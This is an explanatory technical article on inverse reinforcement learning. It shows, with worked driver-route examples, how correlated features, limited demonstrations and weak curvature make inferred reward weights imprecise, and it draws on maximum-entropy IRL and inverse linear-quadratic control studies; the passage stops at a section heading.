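# Imprecise reward weights in inverse reinforcement learning: correlated features and limited demonstrations

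## How reward weights are inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent values from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that scores each action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. For many tasks, the designer cannot specify the reward with any confidence. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a freeway. A reward for matching the speed of the traffic leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and adding those requires more tuning by hand. Recordings of people merging are much easier to get, and IRL uses them to find a reward that would explain how those people drove.

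In the most common version of inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the analyst has chosen in advance, so only the weights have to be estimated. A limited set of demonstrations may leave some weights almost undetermined, even when unlimited demonstrations would determine them all. This happens when two features rise and fall together, or when a feature hardly varies from one demonstration to the next.

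### A driver with two routes

A *state* is the situation an agent is in, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. For a driver, the state might be the junction the car is at, and the action the road to take next. The *dynamics* are the rules for how actions change the state. They are deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and random otherwise. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as the driver's whole trip, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory from the expert, the person or machine being observed.

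A *feature* is a measurable quantity that comes with an action in a state, such as the minutes a stretch of road takes, its length, or its toll. Summing the features over a trajectory τ gives the *feature return* φ(τ), a vector with one entry per feature. A reward linear in the features scores the trajectory as

w·φ(τ) = w₁ × (time) + w₂ × (distance) + w₃ × (toll),

where w is the vector of *reward weights*. Since time, distance and tolls are all costs, a driver's weights on them are normally negative. Take a driver who can reach work by two routes:

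| | Weight | Route A | Route B | Difference x (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | −0.2 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Distance (km) | −0.1 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Toll (dollars) | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Reward | | −6.2 | −6.5 | +0.3 |

With these weights, the driver would pay 40 cents to save a minute and 20 cents to save a kilometre, so route A is very slightly better value despite the toll. An observer can see everything in the table except the weights and the rewards calculated from them.

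### Soft-optimal choice and temperature

A driver who always took the better route would take A every day, and the observer would learn little more than that w·x is not negative. Even a reward of zero everywhere would fit, since it makes all behaviour optimal. Arora and Doshi count this degeneracy among the central difficulties of the field. Real drivers also don't always take the better route.

Many IRL methods therefore treat the expert as following a *soft-optimal policy*, the policy that maximises expected reward plus β times entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are. For a choice with probabilities p it is −Σ p log p, which comes to zero for a certain choice and about 0.69 for a coin toss. The factor β is the *temperature*. If the driver takes A with probability p, the quantity to maximise is

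p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(B) − β[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

Setting its derivative in p to zero gives log(p/(1 − p)) = (r(A) − r(B))/β. The difference in reward is w·x, so at a temperature of 1

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)).

For the driver in the table, w·x is 0.3, and P(A) is 57% at a temperature of 1. With the same weights, the driver would take route A on 95% of days at a temperature of 0.1 and on about 52% at a temperature of 3. Zero weights now predict a 50% chance of each route, which a record of choices can contradict. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so an analyst has to fix the temperature by convention before interpreting the size of a weight. The numbers below use a temperature of 1.

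Economists know this formula as the logit model. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) is the classic treatment, and Bierlaire's lecture slides *Binary choice* use the difference between two travel times as the feature. Economists usually attribute the randomness to influences on the chooser that the analyst does not see. They represent these influences as a random term added to each option's reward, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. The textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of that term (the average squared distance from its mean) as π²/(6μ²), where the scale μ corresponds to 1/β. At a temperature of 1 the variance is 1.64. Its square root, 1.28, is the size of a typical hidden influence and about four times the 0.3 that separates the two routes, which is why the driver's choice varies.

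Longer trips chain many such choices together. The soft-optimal policy then follows from a calculation that works backwards from the destination:

- the value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to;
- the value of a state, V, is β log Σ exp(Q/β), a smoothed version of the maximum over actions;
- the probability of an action is exp((Q − V)/β).

When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the probability of a trajectory τ is the product of these probabilities along it, which is proportional to exp(w·φ(τ)/β).

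Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced this trajectory formula, with the temperature at 1, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they derived it differently. Many distributions over trips have the same average features as the recorded trips. They chose the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that it adds no preference beyond what the averages require. The reward weights are the multipliers in the solution that enforce the match. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, tracked by GPS for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. They described each path by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips. On the 7,403 trips they held back, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that picked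 the fastest route.

The 2008 method handled random dynamics only approximately. The backward calculation above comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). It assumes that an agent choosing an action knows the odds of each possible outcome but not which one will occur. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the simpler trajectory formula, when applied to random dynamics, describes an agent that takes foolish risks, as if it could accept a penalty to make the lucky outcome happen.

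### The fitting loss

To fit the weights, an analyst needs only one summary of the n demonstrations, their mean feature return, written φ̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss to minimise as

L̂(w) = J*(w) − w·φ̂.

The first term, J*(w), is the highest total of expected reward and β times entropy that any policy could reach if w were the true weights. The second is the average reward of the demonstrations under w. A low loss means that the demonstrations score nearly as well as anything could. Both terms are necessary because, with the second alone, an analyst could lower the loss without limit by scaling up weights that give the demonstrations a high reward. Scaling up those weights also raises the score of the best alternative, and J* adds that increase to the loss. The loss does not fall to zero even at the right weights,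 because J* includes an entropy bonus and the second term does not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the approach min-max IRL because it minimises over weights a maximum taken over policies.

Suppose the observer records 100 trips and the driver takes route A on 62 of them. The mean feature return is 21.90 minutes, 13.14 km and $1.24. With the weights in the table, J* is −5.646 and the demonstrations' average return is −6.314, so the loss is 0.668.

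The gradient of the loss, the vector of its slopes in each weight, has a plain meaning. J* is a maximum over policies, and at a maximum a small change in the policy makes no first-order difference. A small change in w therefore alters J* only through the features that the soft-optimal policy already collects, so the slope of J* is that policy's expected feature return. Subtracting the observed average leaves

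gradient = (features the model predicts) − (features observed).

In the example, the model predicts 22.13 minutes, 13.28 km and $1.15, and the gaps between predicted and observed features are 0.23, 0.14 and −0.09. A step against the gradient makes the weights on time and distance more negative and the weight on tolls less negative, and all three changes make route A more attractive. The algorithm in Gleave and Toyer's tutorial repeatedly solves for the soft-optimal policy, compares features and adjusts the weights until predicted and observed features agree. In this example, they agree when the model predicts route A on 62% of trips, which requires w·x to be 0.49. Many combinations of three weights give that sum, so the individual weights are not *identifiable* from these trips, meaning that even unlimited data on the same choice could not determine them. The observer also needs trips with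 other differences x.

### When the loss equals maximum likelihood

A statistician would probably fit a logistic regression to the same 100 trips, using maximum likelihood to pick the weights that give the recorded choices the highest probability. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, this is the same calculation as minimizing the min-max loss. The log-probability of a trajectory is (w·φ(τ) − J*(w))/β, so the loss is −β times the average log-probability of the demonstrations. In the example, −(0.62 log 0.574 + 0.38 log 0.426) is again 0.668. If the driver meets a different pair of routes each day, the starting state is random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's proof also covers this case, provided that J* averages over the pairs the driver actually met.

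When the dynamics are random, the min-max and maximum-likelihood losses are no longer equal in finite samples. If jams add 20 minutes to one trip in ten on route A, 62 trips should include about six jams, but nine would be unremarkable and would raise the mean travel time by more than half a minute. The min-max loss compares this higher mean with a prediction based on the usual number of jams, so the fit makes the driver look more tolerant of long journeys than the choices justify. Maximum likelihood avoids this because it scores only the choices, which the driver makes before any jam occurs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two losses differ by exactly such chance terms, each equal to the value of the state that occurred minus its expected value. These terms have a mean of zero, so the difference shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and Gleave and Toyer therefore treat the equality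 as a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

Maximum likelihood has a computational drawback when the dynamics are random, because its loss need not be convex. The min-max loss is always convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with a single demonstration in which two settings of the weights have likelihood losses of 1.29 and 1.48, while the setting halfway between them has a higher loss of 1.64. They say it is still an open question whether any tractable method makes the best possible use of the data under random dynamics. The problem does not arise for the two-route driver, because the routes take a fixed time.

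### How sampling noise reaches the weights

The demonstrations, and therefore their sampling error, enter the min-max loss only through φ̂. A driver with the weights in the table takes route A with probability 57.4% each day, but the number of route A trips in 100 days will usually differ from the expected 57.4. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its error over repeated samples. For an average of n independent observations, it is the square root of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one observation. A single choice, scored 1 for route A and 0 for route B, has a variance of 0.574 × 0.426, or 0.244. The standard error of route A's share over 100 trips is therefore 4.9 percentage points, so the 62 trips in the example are within one standard error of the expected number. Over 10,000 trips, the standard error would be about half a percentage point.

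If φ_E is the expert's true expected feature return and L the loss that unlimited data would give, then

L̂(w) = L(w) − w·(φ̂ − φ_E).

Sampling error changes the slope of the loss but not its curvature, which shifts the minimum. In the example, the minimum moves from the true w·x of 0.30 to 0.49, which overstates the driver's preference for route A by more than 60%. The loss on the 100 trips is 0.668 at the true value and 0.664 at the minimum, so fits that are almost equally good can imply quite different preferences.

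How far the minimum moves depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the tilt. The *curvature matrix*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives this curvature. Such matrices are usually interpreted through their eigenvalues. An *eigenvalue* is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector along a direction that the matrix does not turn. A covariance matrix contains the variances of several quantities and the extent to which they vary together, and each of its eigenvalues is the variance along one such direction. For the two-route driver, the covariance matrix of the feature return has one eigenvalue of 9.3, in the direction of x, and two of zero, because switching routes changes time, distance and toll only in fixed proportion.

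Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that they had sample averages of the features rather than true ones, and they cited a standard bound on the error in those averages. That bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but it does not cover the reward weights w. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small error in the averages φ̂ can produce a large error in w.

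## Weights that are identifiable but imprecise

The weights are not identifiable along a direction in which the loss is exactly flat. If the loss curves very slightly in that direction, they are identifiable, but estimating them precisely may take far more demonstrations than anyone can collect. Precision depends on how far an estimate from n demonstrations typically falls from the true weights, and a proof of identifiability does not establish that distance.

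Both identifiability and precision depend on the curvature matrix H. A direction v is a vector of length one, and moving along it changes the weights in fixed proportion. The curvature of the loss along v is v·Hv, and the directions in which it is zero form the *kernel* of H. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two weight vectors lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference lies in the kernel. The weights are therefore identifiable if every eigenvalue of H is positive. If an eigenvalue is positive but small, it corresponds to a *weak direction*, along which the weights are identifiable but hard to estimate.

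### Rank tests

A direction lies in the kernel when the agent's actions cannot affect the matching combination of features. Suppose an analyst includes as a feature the net climb of each stretch of road, the height of its end minus the height of its start. Every route from home to work has the same total net climb, so the driver's weight on it does not affect any choice, and no record of choices can reveal it. The same is true of any reward of the form ψ(s) − E[ψ(s′)], where ψ is a function of the state s and s′ is the next state. The terms cancel along the trip, and the remainder does not depend, on average, on the agent's actions. Researchers call such an addition *potential shaping*. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) name one other source of zero curvature, which is changes to the reward in states that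 the agent can never reach.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), worked out how much freedom potential shaping leaves. For a soft-optimal expert with policy π, every reward that explains the behaviour has the form

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor, by which the expert counts later rewards for less. The function ψ is arbitrary and has one free number per state, so a single environment cannot identify a reward that may take any value in every state. Observing the same expert under sufficiently different dynamics, or with a different discount factor, leaves only an unknown constant.

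Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how to calculate whether two environments are "sufficiently different". They combined the transition probabilities of both environments into one matrix and computed its *rank*, the number of linearly independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. They also gave a version for rewards that are linear in features. Shehab and colleagues (2024), in *Learning true objectives*, derived similar tests for tasks of fixed length and showed how the choice of features can remove ambiguity. When the list of features is short, often no combination of them amounts to potential shaping, and one environment is then enough.

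Control engineers already had a related test. In *Inverse optimal control from incomplete trajectory observations* (2021), Jin and colleagues built a "recovery matrix" from a recorded segment of a trajectory. The matrix's rank shows whether the segment is long enough to determine the weights, and it never decreases as the segment grows.

An analyst can run the tests of Rolland and Shehab before seeing any demonstrations, because they require only the dynamics and the features. However, the tests have only two outcomes, pass or fail. Rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue of 0.00001 counts as much as an eigenvalue of 10. Even this number is somewhat arbitrary in practice, because rounding turns an exact zero into a number such as 10⁻¹⁶. Software therefore has to treat everything below some threshold as zero, and for a nearly singular matrix the choice of threshold decides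 the result. An analyst whose problem passes the test knows that unlimited data would be enough, but not whether 100 demonstrations would be.

### Deriving the curvature matrix

Computing the eigenvalues requires a formula for H, which is easiest to derive when the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. The log-probability of a trajectory τ is then (w·φ(τ) − J*(w))/β, and its gradient with respect to the weights is (φ(τ) − φ̄)/β, where φ̄ is the model's expected feature return. Raising a weight therefore makes a trajectory more likely if it has more of that feature than the model's average.

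Since the demonstrations tilt the loss without changing its curvature, H is the matrix of slopes of φ̄. Now φ̄ is the sum of P(τ)φ(τ) over all trajectories, and the slope of P(τ) is P(τ) times the slope of its logarithm. The entry of H for features i and j is therefore

H_ij = Σ P(τ) φ_i(τ) (φ_j(τ) − φ̄_j)/β,

which is the covariance of the two features divided by the temperature. For the whole matrix,

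H = Cov[φ(τ)]/β.

The curvature of the loss along a direction v is the variance of the feature combination v·φ(τ) across the trajectories the policy produces, divided by β. Net climb is the same for all of these trajectories, so the curvature in its direction is zero.

When the dynamics are random, trajectories vary partly because of luck, which carries no information about the agent's preferences, so the derivation has to start from single actions. The log-probability of action a in state s is (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β. Working backwards from the last step, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the slope of Q in weight i is the amount of feature i the agent can expect to collect from then on if it takes action a. The slope of V is the amount it can expect before choosing an action. The difference is the action's *feature advantage*, which is how much more of the feature the agent will collect,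 on average, by taking this action now instead of drawing one from its policy.

Let D_t be the vector of feature advantages at step t, with one entry per feature, and let Z be the sum of these vectors along a trajectory. The slope of the trajectory's log-probability is Z/β. The feature return itself splits into three parts,

φ(τ) = φ̄ + Z + M,

where M collects the luck: at each step, the amount by which the state that occurred changed the agent's prospects, compared with the average over states that could have occurred. Repeating the earlier calculation gives H as the average of φ(τ)Zᵀ, divided by β. (The product of one vector with another transposed is the matrix of all products of their entries.) The constant φ̄ contributes nothing because Z has a mean of zero, and M contributes nothing because luck is uncorrelated with the choices. That leaves

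H = E[ZZᵀ]/β = (1/β) Σ_t E[D_t D_tᵀ].

The second equality holds because the feature advantages at different steps are also uncorrelated. Each decision in a trajectory therefore adds separately to the curvature, but it adds nothing in a direction where all available actions lead to the same expected features. H/β is the Fisher information matrix, the standard measure of how much information an observation provides about a parameter.

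The two kinds of variation can differ widely, as they do when traffic jams add 20 minutes to one trip in ten on route A. Route A then takes 22 minutes on average, against 25 for route B, and a driver with the same weights takes it on 47.5% of days. The average trip takes about 23.6 minutes, so the feature advantage in time is −1.57 minutes for route A and +1.43 for route B, and the average of its square is 2.2. The variance of the recorded travel times is 19.3, and nearly all of it comes from jams that the driver did not choose.

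A random starting state is another source of chance variation. If the driver begins from a different junction each day, the trips will differ for that reason alone. H averages the covariance within each starting point and ignores the differences between them.

### From curvature to standard errors

At the fitted weights ŵ the loss on n demonstrations is level, so the slope of the unlimited-data loss L there must equal the sampling error in the average features, φ̂ − φ_E. Close to the minimum w* of L, its slope is roughly H(w − w*). Putting the two together,

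ŵ − w* ≈ H⁻¹(φ̂ − φ_E).

The inverse matrix H⁻¹ divides the sampling error by the curvature, direction by direction. If Σ is the covariance of the expert's feature returns, the covariance of the average φ̂ is Σ/n, and the covariance of the estimated weights is approximately

H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n.

This is a classical result for estimators that minimise an average loss, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it as the benchmark for their finite-sample theorems. It is exact only in the limit of large n, and it requires H to have no zero eigenvalue.

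With deterministic dynamics, a fixed start and an expert who really is soft-optimal, the model's trajectories have the same distribution as the expert's, so Σ equals βH. One factor of H cancels and the covariance becomes βH⁻¹/n. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the standard error of the estimate is then

√(β/(nλ)).

Since λ is the variance of a feature combination divided by β, the standard error also equals β/(s√n), where s is the standard deviation of that combination across trips. With a temperature of 1, 100 demonstrations and eigenvalues of 4 and 0.04, the standard error is 0.05 along the first direction and 0.5 along the second. Reducing the second to 0.05 would require 10,000 demonstrations.

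The *condition number* of H is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which is 100 in this case. Its square root is the ratio of the largest standard error to the smallest. To estimate the weakest direction as precisely as the strongest is estimated now, an analyst would have to multiply the number of demonstrations by the condition number. An eigenvector usually mixes several weights, so one weak direction can make many of them imprecise. If the weak direction in the example raises one weight and lowers another by the same amount, each weight has a standard error of 0.36, but their sum has a standard error of only 0.07.

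The condition number depends on the units of the features. If an analyst switches from minutes to seconds, the variance of travel time rises 3,600-fold and the eigenvalues change, even though the demonstrations contain the same information. The condition number also measures only relative precision. If the eigenvalues are all 0.001, it is a perfect 1, yet an analyst with 100 demonstrations would know nothing useful about the weights in any direction. To judge absolute precision, an analyst has to look at the smallest eigenvalue, using units in which a change of one is about equally important for every weight.

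Random dynamics make weak directions worse. The expert's feature returns then vary because of luck as well as choice, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for a soft-optimal expert Σ equals βH plus a second matrix, the covariance due to the dynamics. Along an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, the variance of the estimate becomes

β/(nλ) + (variance of v·φ(τ) due to luck)/(nλ²).

The second term has λ squared in the denominator, so if the curvature λ is ten times smaller, the first term grows tenfold and the second grows a hundredfold unless the luck in that direction shrinks too. In the traffic jam example, suppose the analyst knows the weights on distance and tolls and wants to estimate only the weight on time, whose true value is −0.2. With 100 trips, the standard error of the min-max estimate is 0.20, as large as the weight. The maximum likelihood estimate does not have the second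 term, and its standard error is 0.07.

If the curvature in some direction is exactly zero, chance variation in the recorded trips can push a fitted weight to an extreme value. Suppose an analyst includes minutes of rain among the features. The driver's choices do not affect the weather, so the curvature in that direction is zero, but the recorded trips will have had slightly more or less rain than expected. The min-max loss then has a constant slope in that direction, so the fitted weight on rain moves to whatever limit the analyst has imposed. Villin and colleagues prevent this by projecting the recorded features onto the directions with positive curvature before fitting.

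### Precision depends on what the expert values

The formula for H involves averages over the soft-optimal policy's trajectories, so H depends on the weights w. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the kernel of H, and therefore identifiability, is the same for every w. A soft-optimal policy gives every available action some probability, so changing the weights changes how often each trajectory occurs but not which trajectories are possible. Under deterministic dynamics with a fixed start, a direction v belongs to the kernel if v·φ(τ) has the same value on all possible trajectories, a condition that does not involve w. An analyst can therefore run a rank test without any data.

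The positive eigenvalues change with the weights. For a choice between two options whose features differ by x, the curvature matrix is p(1 − p)xxᵀ/β, where p is the probability of the first option. The kernel consists of every direction at right angles to x. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the expert is indifferent and falls towards zero as the expert becomes nearly certain to choose one option.

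A driver picks between a toll road and a free road on 1,000 days. Each road has the better scenery on half of the days, and the driver's weight on scenery is 0.2. If the driver does not mind the toll, the two roads are close to equal every day, and the standard error of the scenery weight is about 0.06, so the estimate will usually be clearly positive. If the toll outweighs everything else by 5 units of reward, the driver takes the free road on more than 99% of days regardless of the scenery, and the standard error is about 0.39, almost twice the weight. The strong preference about the toll makes the weak preference about scenery hard to estimate, even though the roads, the scenery, the number of days and the result of any rank test are the same in both cases.

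Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the weights move by a distance d, the curvature in any direction changes by at most a factor of exp(Bd/β), where B is an upper bound on the length of the vector Z. For the toll road, moving the toll weight by 5 could change the curvature by a factor of up to about 1,200, and the actual factor is about 37. Under this bound, no finite change in the weights can turn a positive eigenvalue into zero. However, the bound still allows eigenvalues to decline exponentially, so identifiable weights can become arbitrarily imprecise.

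The standard errors depend on H at the true weights, which the analyst does not know, so the usual approach is to calculate H at the estimate. This works well if the estimate is close to the true weights, but if it is far off, as it may be along a weak direction, the calculated standard errors can be wrong too. Villin and colleagues use the curvature to decide which of several dynamics to observe next. They begin with a warm-up phase, rotating through all the dynamics until the curvature at the estimate matches the true curvature to within a constant factor.

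### Two cases from linear-quadratic control

In some control theory problems, researchers have proved that the weights are identifiable but still had trouble recovering them. In *linear-quadratic control*, the state is a vector s of numbers such as positions and speeds, and the agent applies a vector of controls u. The state changes linearly, s_{t+1} = Fs_t + Gu_t, and the agent minimises the sum over time of a quadratic cost, s·Cs + u·Ru. The matrix C penalises deviations of the state from zero, and R penalises effort. The best control is always the current state multiplied by a matrix called the *feedback gain*. The inverse problem is to recover C, and sometimes R, from recorded behaviour. This is again a problem of finding reward weights, because the entries of C multiply products of state variables, which are the features. However, the expert in these studies is exactly optimal, so the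 error comes from sensors and computer arithmetic rather than the expert's choices.

Zhang and Ringh (2021), in *Inverse linear-quadratic discrete-time finite-horizon optimal control for indistinguishable homogeneous agents*, study a problem motivated by flocks and crowds, in which an observer sees snapshots of many identical agents but cannot tell which agent moved where between snapshots. The observer knows F and G, the cost of effort is fixed at R = I (the identity matrix), and the cost of the final state uses the same C as the other steps. Zhang and Ringh prove that C is identifiable, whatever its value, if there are more time steps than state variables. For noiseless data, they also construct a convex optimisation problem whose only solution is the true C.

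Solving that problem nevertheless turned out to be numerically difficult for some systems. Zhang and Ringh argue that the cause is ill-conditioning in the inverse problem itself, so a better solver would not remove it. They trace it through the conditions for optimal control, which express each control as

−u_t = Gᵀ[Cs_{t+1} + FᵀCs_{t+2} + (Fᵀ)²Cs_{t+3} + …].

The cost matrix C influences the controls only after multiplication by Gᵀ, GᵀFᵀ, Gᵀ(Fᵀ)² and so on. The transposes of these matrices, G, FG, F²G and so on, are the blocks of the *controllability matrix*, whose columns are the directions in which the controls can push the state within one step, two steps and more. Zhang and Ringh assume that the system is controllable, which means that this matrix has full rank. This condition also either holds or fails, and a matrix can have full rank while being very close to one that doesn't.

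For example, suppose a system has two state variables and one control that pushes both equally. The first variable keeps its value from step to step, while the second grows by 1%. The columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). They are linearly independent, so the system is controllable, but the condition number is about 400. If a change in C adds the same amount c to both entries of Cs at some later time, the control changes by at least 2c. If the change instead adds c to one entry and subtracts it from the other, the control changes by zero when that time is one step ahead, 0.01c when it is two steps ahead and 0.02c when it is three. Quite different cost matrices therefore lead to almost the same controls, and an error in the third decimal place of the data can hide the difference.

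*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no conditions with numbers. Its problem is harder because time is continuous and the observer has noisy recordings of states and controls but knows neither the dynamics nor the costs. Without further assumptions, the costs are not identifiable. Multiplying all of them by the same factor does not change the behavior, so Yu and colleagues fix the overall scale of R. If there are fewer controls than state variables, a form of potential shaping also allows changes in the running cost C to be offset by changes in the cost of the final state. They rule this out by assuming that the final cost is a known multiple of C.

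Their method works in stages, and each stage has its own conditioning index:

- The state index is the smallest eigenvalue, at any time, of the matrix of squares and products of the recorded states, summed over demonstrations. If it is small, the demonstrations hardly explore some combination of state variables, and the observer cannot tell how the expert would respond to it.
- The gain index is the smallest eigenvalue of a similar matrix for changes in the feedback gain over time. An observer sees only the combined effect of the system's own motion and the expert's control, and can separate the two only if the gain varies.
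- The cost index is the smallest violation of the optimality conditions that any change of size one in C and R can produce, once the scale is fixed. If it is small, there is a different set of costs for which the recorded behaviour would be almost optimal.

If the expert's starting states are varied enough and the gain and cost indices are positive, the dynamics and costs are identifiable. When C has only positive eigenvalues, a positive cost index is also necessary. Checking that the indices are positive is a rank test in another form, but their size matters in the error bounds. For the last stage, Yu and colleagues prove that the error in the costs is at most 2/(c − δ) times the disturbance that noise and earlier errors cause in the optimality conditions. Here c is the cost index on the sampling grid, and δ is the error in the matrix that represents those conditions. With δ at 0.1, the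 multiplier is 5 if c is 0.5 and 40 if c is 0.15. The bound gives no guarantee once δ reaches c.

Tests of the method used simulated masses joined by springs and dampers, with the signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise. For two masses, going from 30 to 1,000 demonstrations reduced the median squared error in the costs from 0.064 to 0.016. For six masses, it fell from 0.110 to 0.024. The errors shrank by factors of about 4 and 5, far less than the factor of 33 expected if squared error were inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The smoothing step at the start of the method is a likely reason, because its window stayed the same width throughout and the step's error bound does not shrink as demonstrations are added.

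A further experiment made the problem ill-conditioned on purpose, using a system with four state variables and two controls. The reference setting had 16 demonstrations of two seconds each, and all three indices were clearly positive. In an earlier test with the same settings, the median squared errors were 0.079 for the dynamics and 0.059 for the costs. The two degraded settings gave the following averages over 30 runs:

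| | Short recordings | Cost stage cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 8 | 12 |
| Data used | first 0.2 s of a 4 s task | full 2 s, but only the first 3% for the costs |
| State index | 0.028 | 0.388 |
| Gain index | 0.005 | 1.873 |
| Cost index | about 0 | 0.056 |
| Squared error in the dynamics | 2.00 | 0.066 |

With short recordings, the estimates of both the dynamics and the costs were poor. The squared error in the costs was 0.677, and the recovered model's predicted behaviour barely resembled the expert's. In the other setting, the dynamics estimates were as accurate as in the reference case, but the cost estimates and predicted behaviour were much worse. The indices matched these failures, which makes them useful for diagnosis. Yu and colleagues suggest longer or more varied recordings in the first case, and more data from late in the task or a different description of the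 costs in the second.

Three settings on one system are too few to establish how error grows as an index shrinks. Like the condition number, the indices also depend on the choice of units. In the setting with short recordings, the experimenters reduced the starting states to a fifth of a reference scale, which by itself makes the state index 25 times smaller. But they set the noise in proportion to the signal, so it shrank by the same factor, and in a linear system this leaves the accuracy of the estimates unchanged. The loss of accuracy must have come from the short recordings and the small number of demonstrations.

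Errors in the estimated dynamics also carry over into the estimated costs. On the six-mass system with 1,200 demonstrations and noisier data, Yu and colleagues compared their method with one that differed only in estimating the dynamics by ordinary least squares. Using the variation in the gain cut the median squared error in the dynamics from 0.077 to 0.036 and the error in the costs from 0.155 to 0.055.

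## Features that move together

Weak directions often come from features that rise and fall together. The quicker of two routes is usually also the shorter one, so a driver who takes it could care about time, distance or both. The observer can tell these apart mainly from trips where the quicker route is longer, and there may be few of them.

For a choice between two options, let x_k be the difference between them in feature k. The best linear prediction of x_k from the differences in the other features leaves a remainder e:

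x_k = Σ a_j x_j + e.

The features are *collinear* if e is zero in every choice, in which case the curvature matrix H has a zero eigenvalue. They are *near-collinear* if the mean square of e is positive but a small fraction of the mean square of x_k. Both means weight each choice by p(1 − p), as H does, where p is the probability that the expert picks the first option.

### A thousand choices between two routes

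Suppose the driver chooses between two toll-free routes on 1,000 days, and the routes differ from day to day. Let x₁ be the time that route A saves over route B and x₂ the distance it saves, each negative when B is better. Both savings average zero, and their standard deviations are 1.5 minutes and 1 km. If the analyst measures each saving in standard deviations, the earlier weights of 0.2 per minute and 0.1 per kilometre become 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are positive because the features are now savings instead of costs.

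Let r be the correlation between the two savings. Savings of this size rarely make the driver's choice lopsided, so p(1 − p) stays close to its maximum of 1/4. H then has entries of about 1/4 on the diagonal and r/4 off it. Its eigenvalues are (1 + r)/4, for raising both weights together, and (1 − r)/4, for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. At a temperature of 1, the covariance of the estimates is H⁻¹/n, which gives a variance of

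- 4/(n(1 − r²)) for each weight,
- 8/(n(1 + r)) for their sum,
- 8/(n(1 − r)) for their difference.

With 1,000 choices, the standard errors are:

| Correlation r | Each weight | Sum | Difference | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.126 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.283 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.448 | 0.063 | 0.894 | 199 |

The correlation makes the sum of the weights slightly easier to estimate and the difference much harder. If the savings follow a normal distribution with r = 0.99, the quicker route is the longer one on only about 45 of the 1,000 days. On those days the two routes differ by an average of only about 8 seconds and 90 metres, so the driver is almost equally likely to choose either one, whatever the weights are.

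The weights (0.9, −0.5) have the same sum as the true ones but imply that the driver enjoys a longer drive. At r = 0.99, they reduce the total log-likelihood of the 1,000 choices by only about 0.9 on average. The data are then about two and a half times as likely under the true weights, which is very weak evidence against such a different account of the driver.

### Wrong signs

At r = 0.99, the estimated weight on time is negative in about 25% of samples and the estimated weight on distance in about 41%. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.99, so when one is too high, the other is almost always too low by a similar amount. The estimates are practically never both negative, because their sum is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.063. The two percentages can therefore be added, so one of the weights has the wrong sign in about two-thirds of samples. In 41% of samples, distance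 appears to matter more to the driver than time.

If time savings and distance savings were uncorrelated, the weight on time would almost never have the wrong sign, and the weight on distance would have the wrong sign in about 6% of samples. At r = 0.9, the weight on distance already has the wrong sign in 25% of samples.

With a standard error of 0.45, an estimate of −0.2 is not evidence that the driver likes long trips. Keeping only statistically significant estimates is a poor safeguard against such errors. At r = 0.99, the weight on distance passes the usual 5% test in about 6% of samples. An estimate must be nearly nine times the true value in size to pass, and a quarter of those that pass have the wrong sign.

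Dropping distance from the model makes the standard error on the time weight small again, at 0.063. The estimated weight is then about 0.40, but it combines the value of saving time with the value of the distance usually saved along with it. That may be enough for the analyst, as long as time and distance savings stay correlated.

If operators of tolled express lanes raise the toll when the free lanes slow down, the toll and the time saved rise together. Drivers' choices then provide little information about how much money a minute is worth to them. Leaving either feature out of the model would bias the estimated weight on the other.

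### The variance inflation factor

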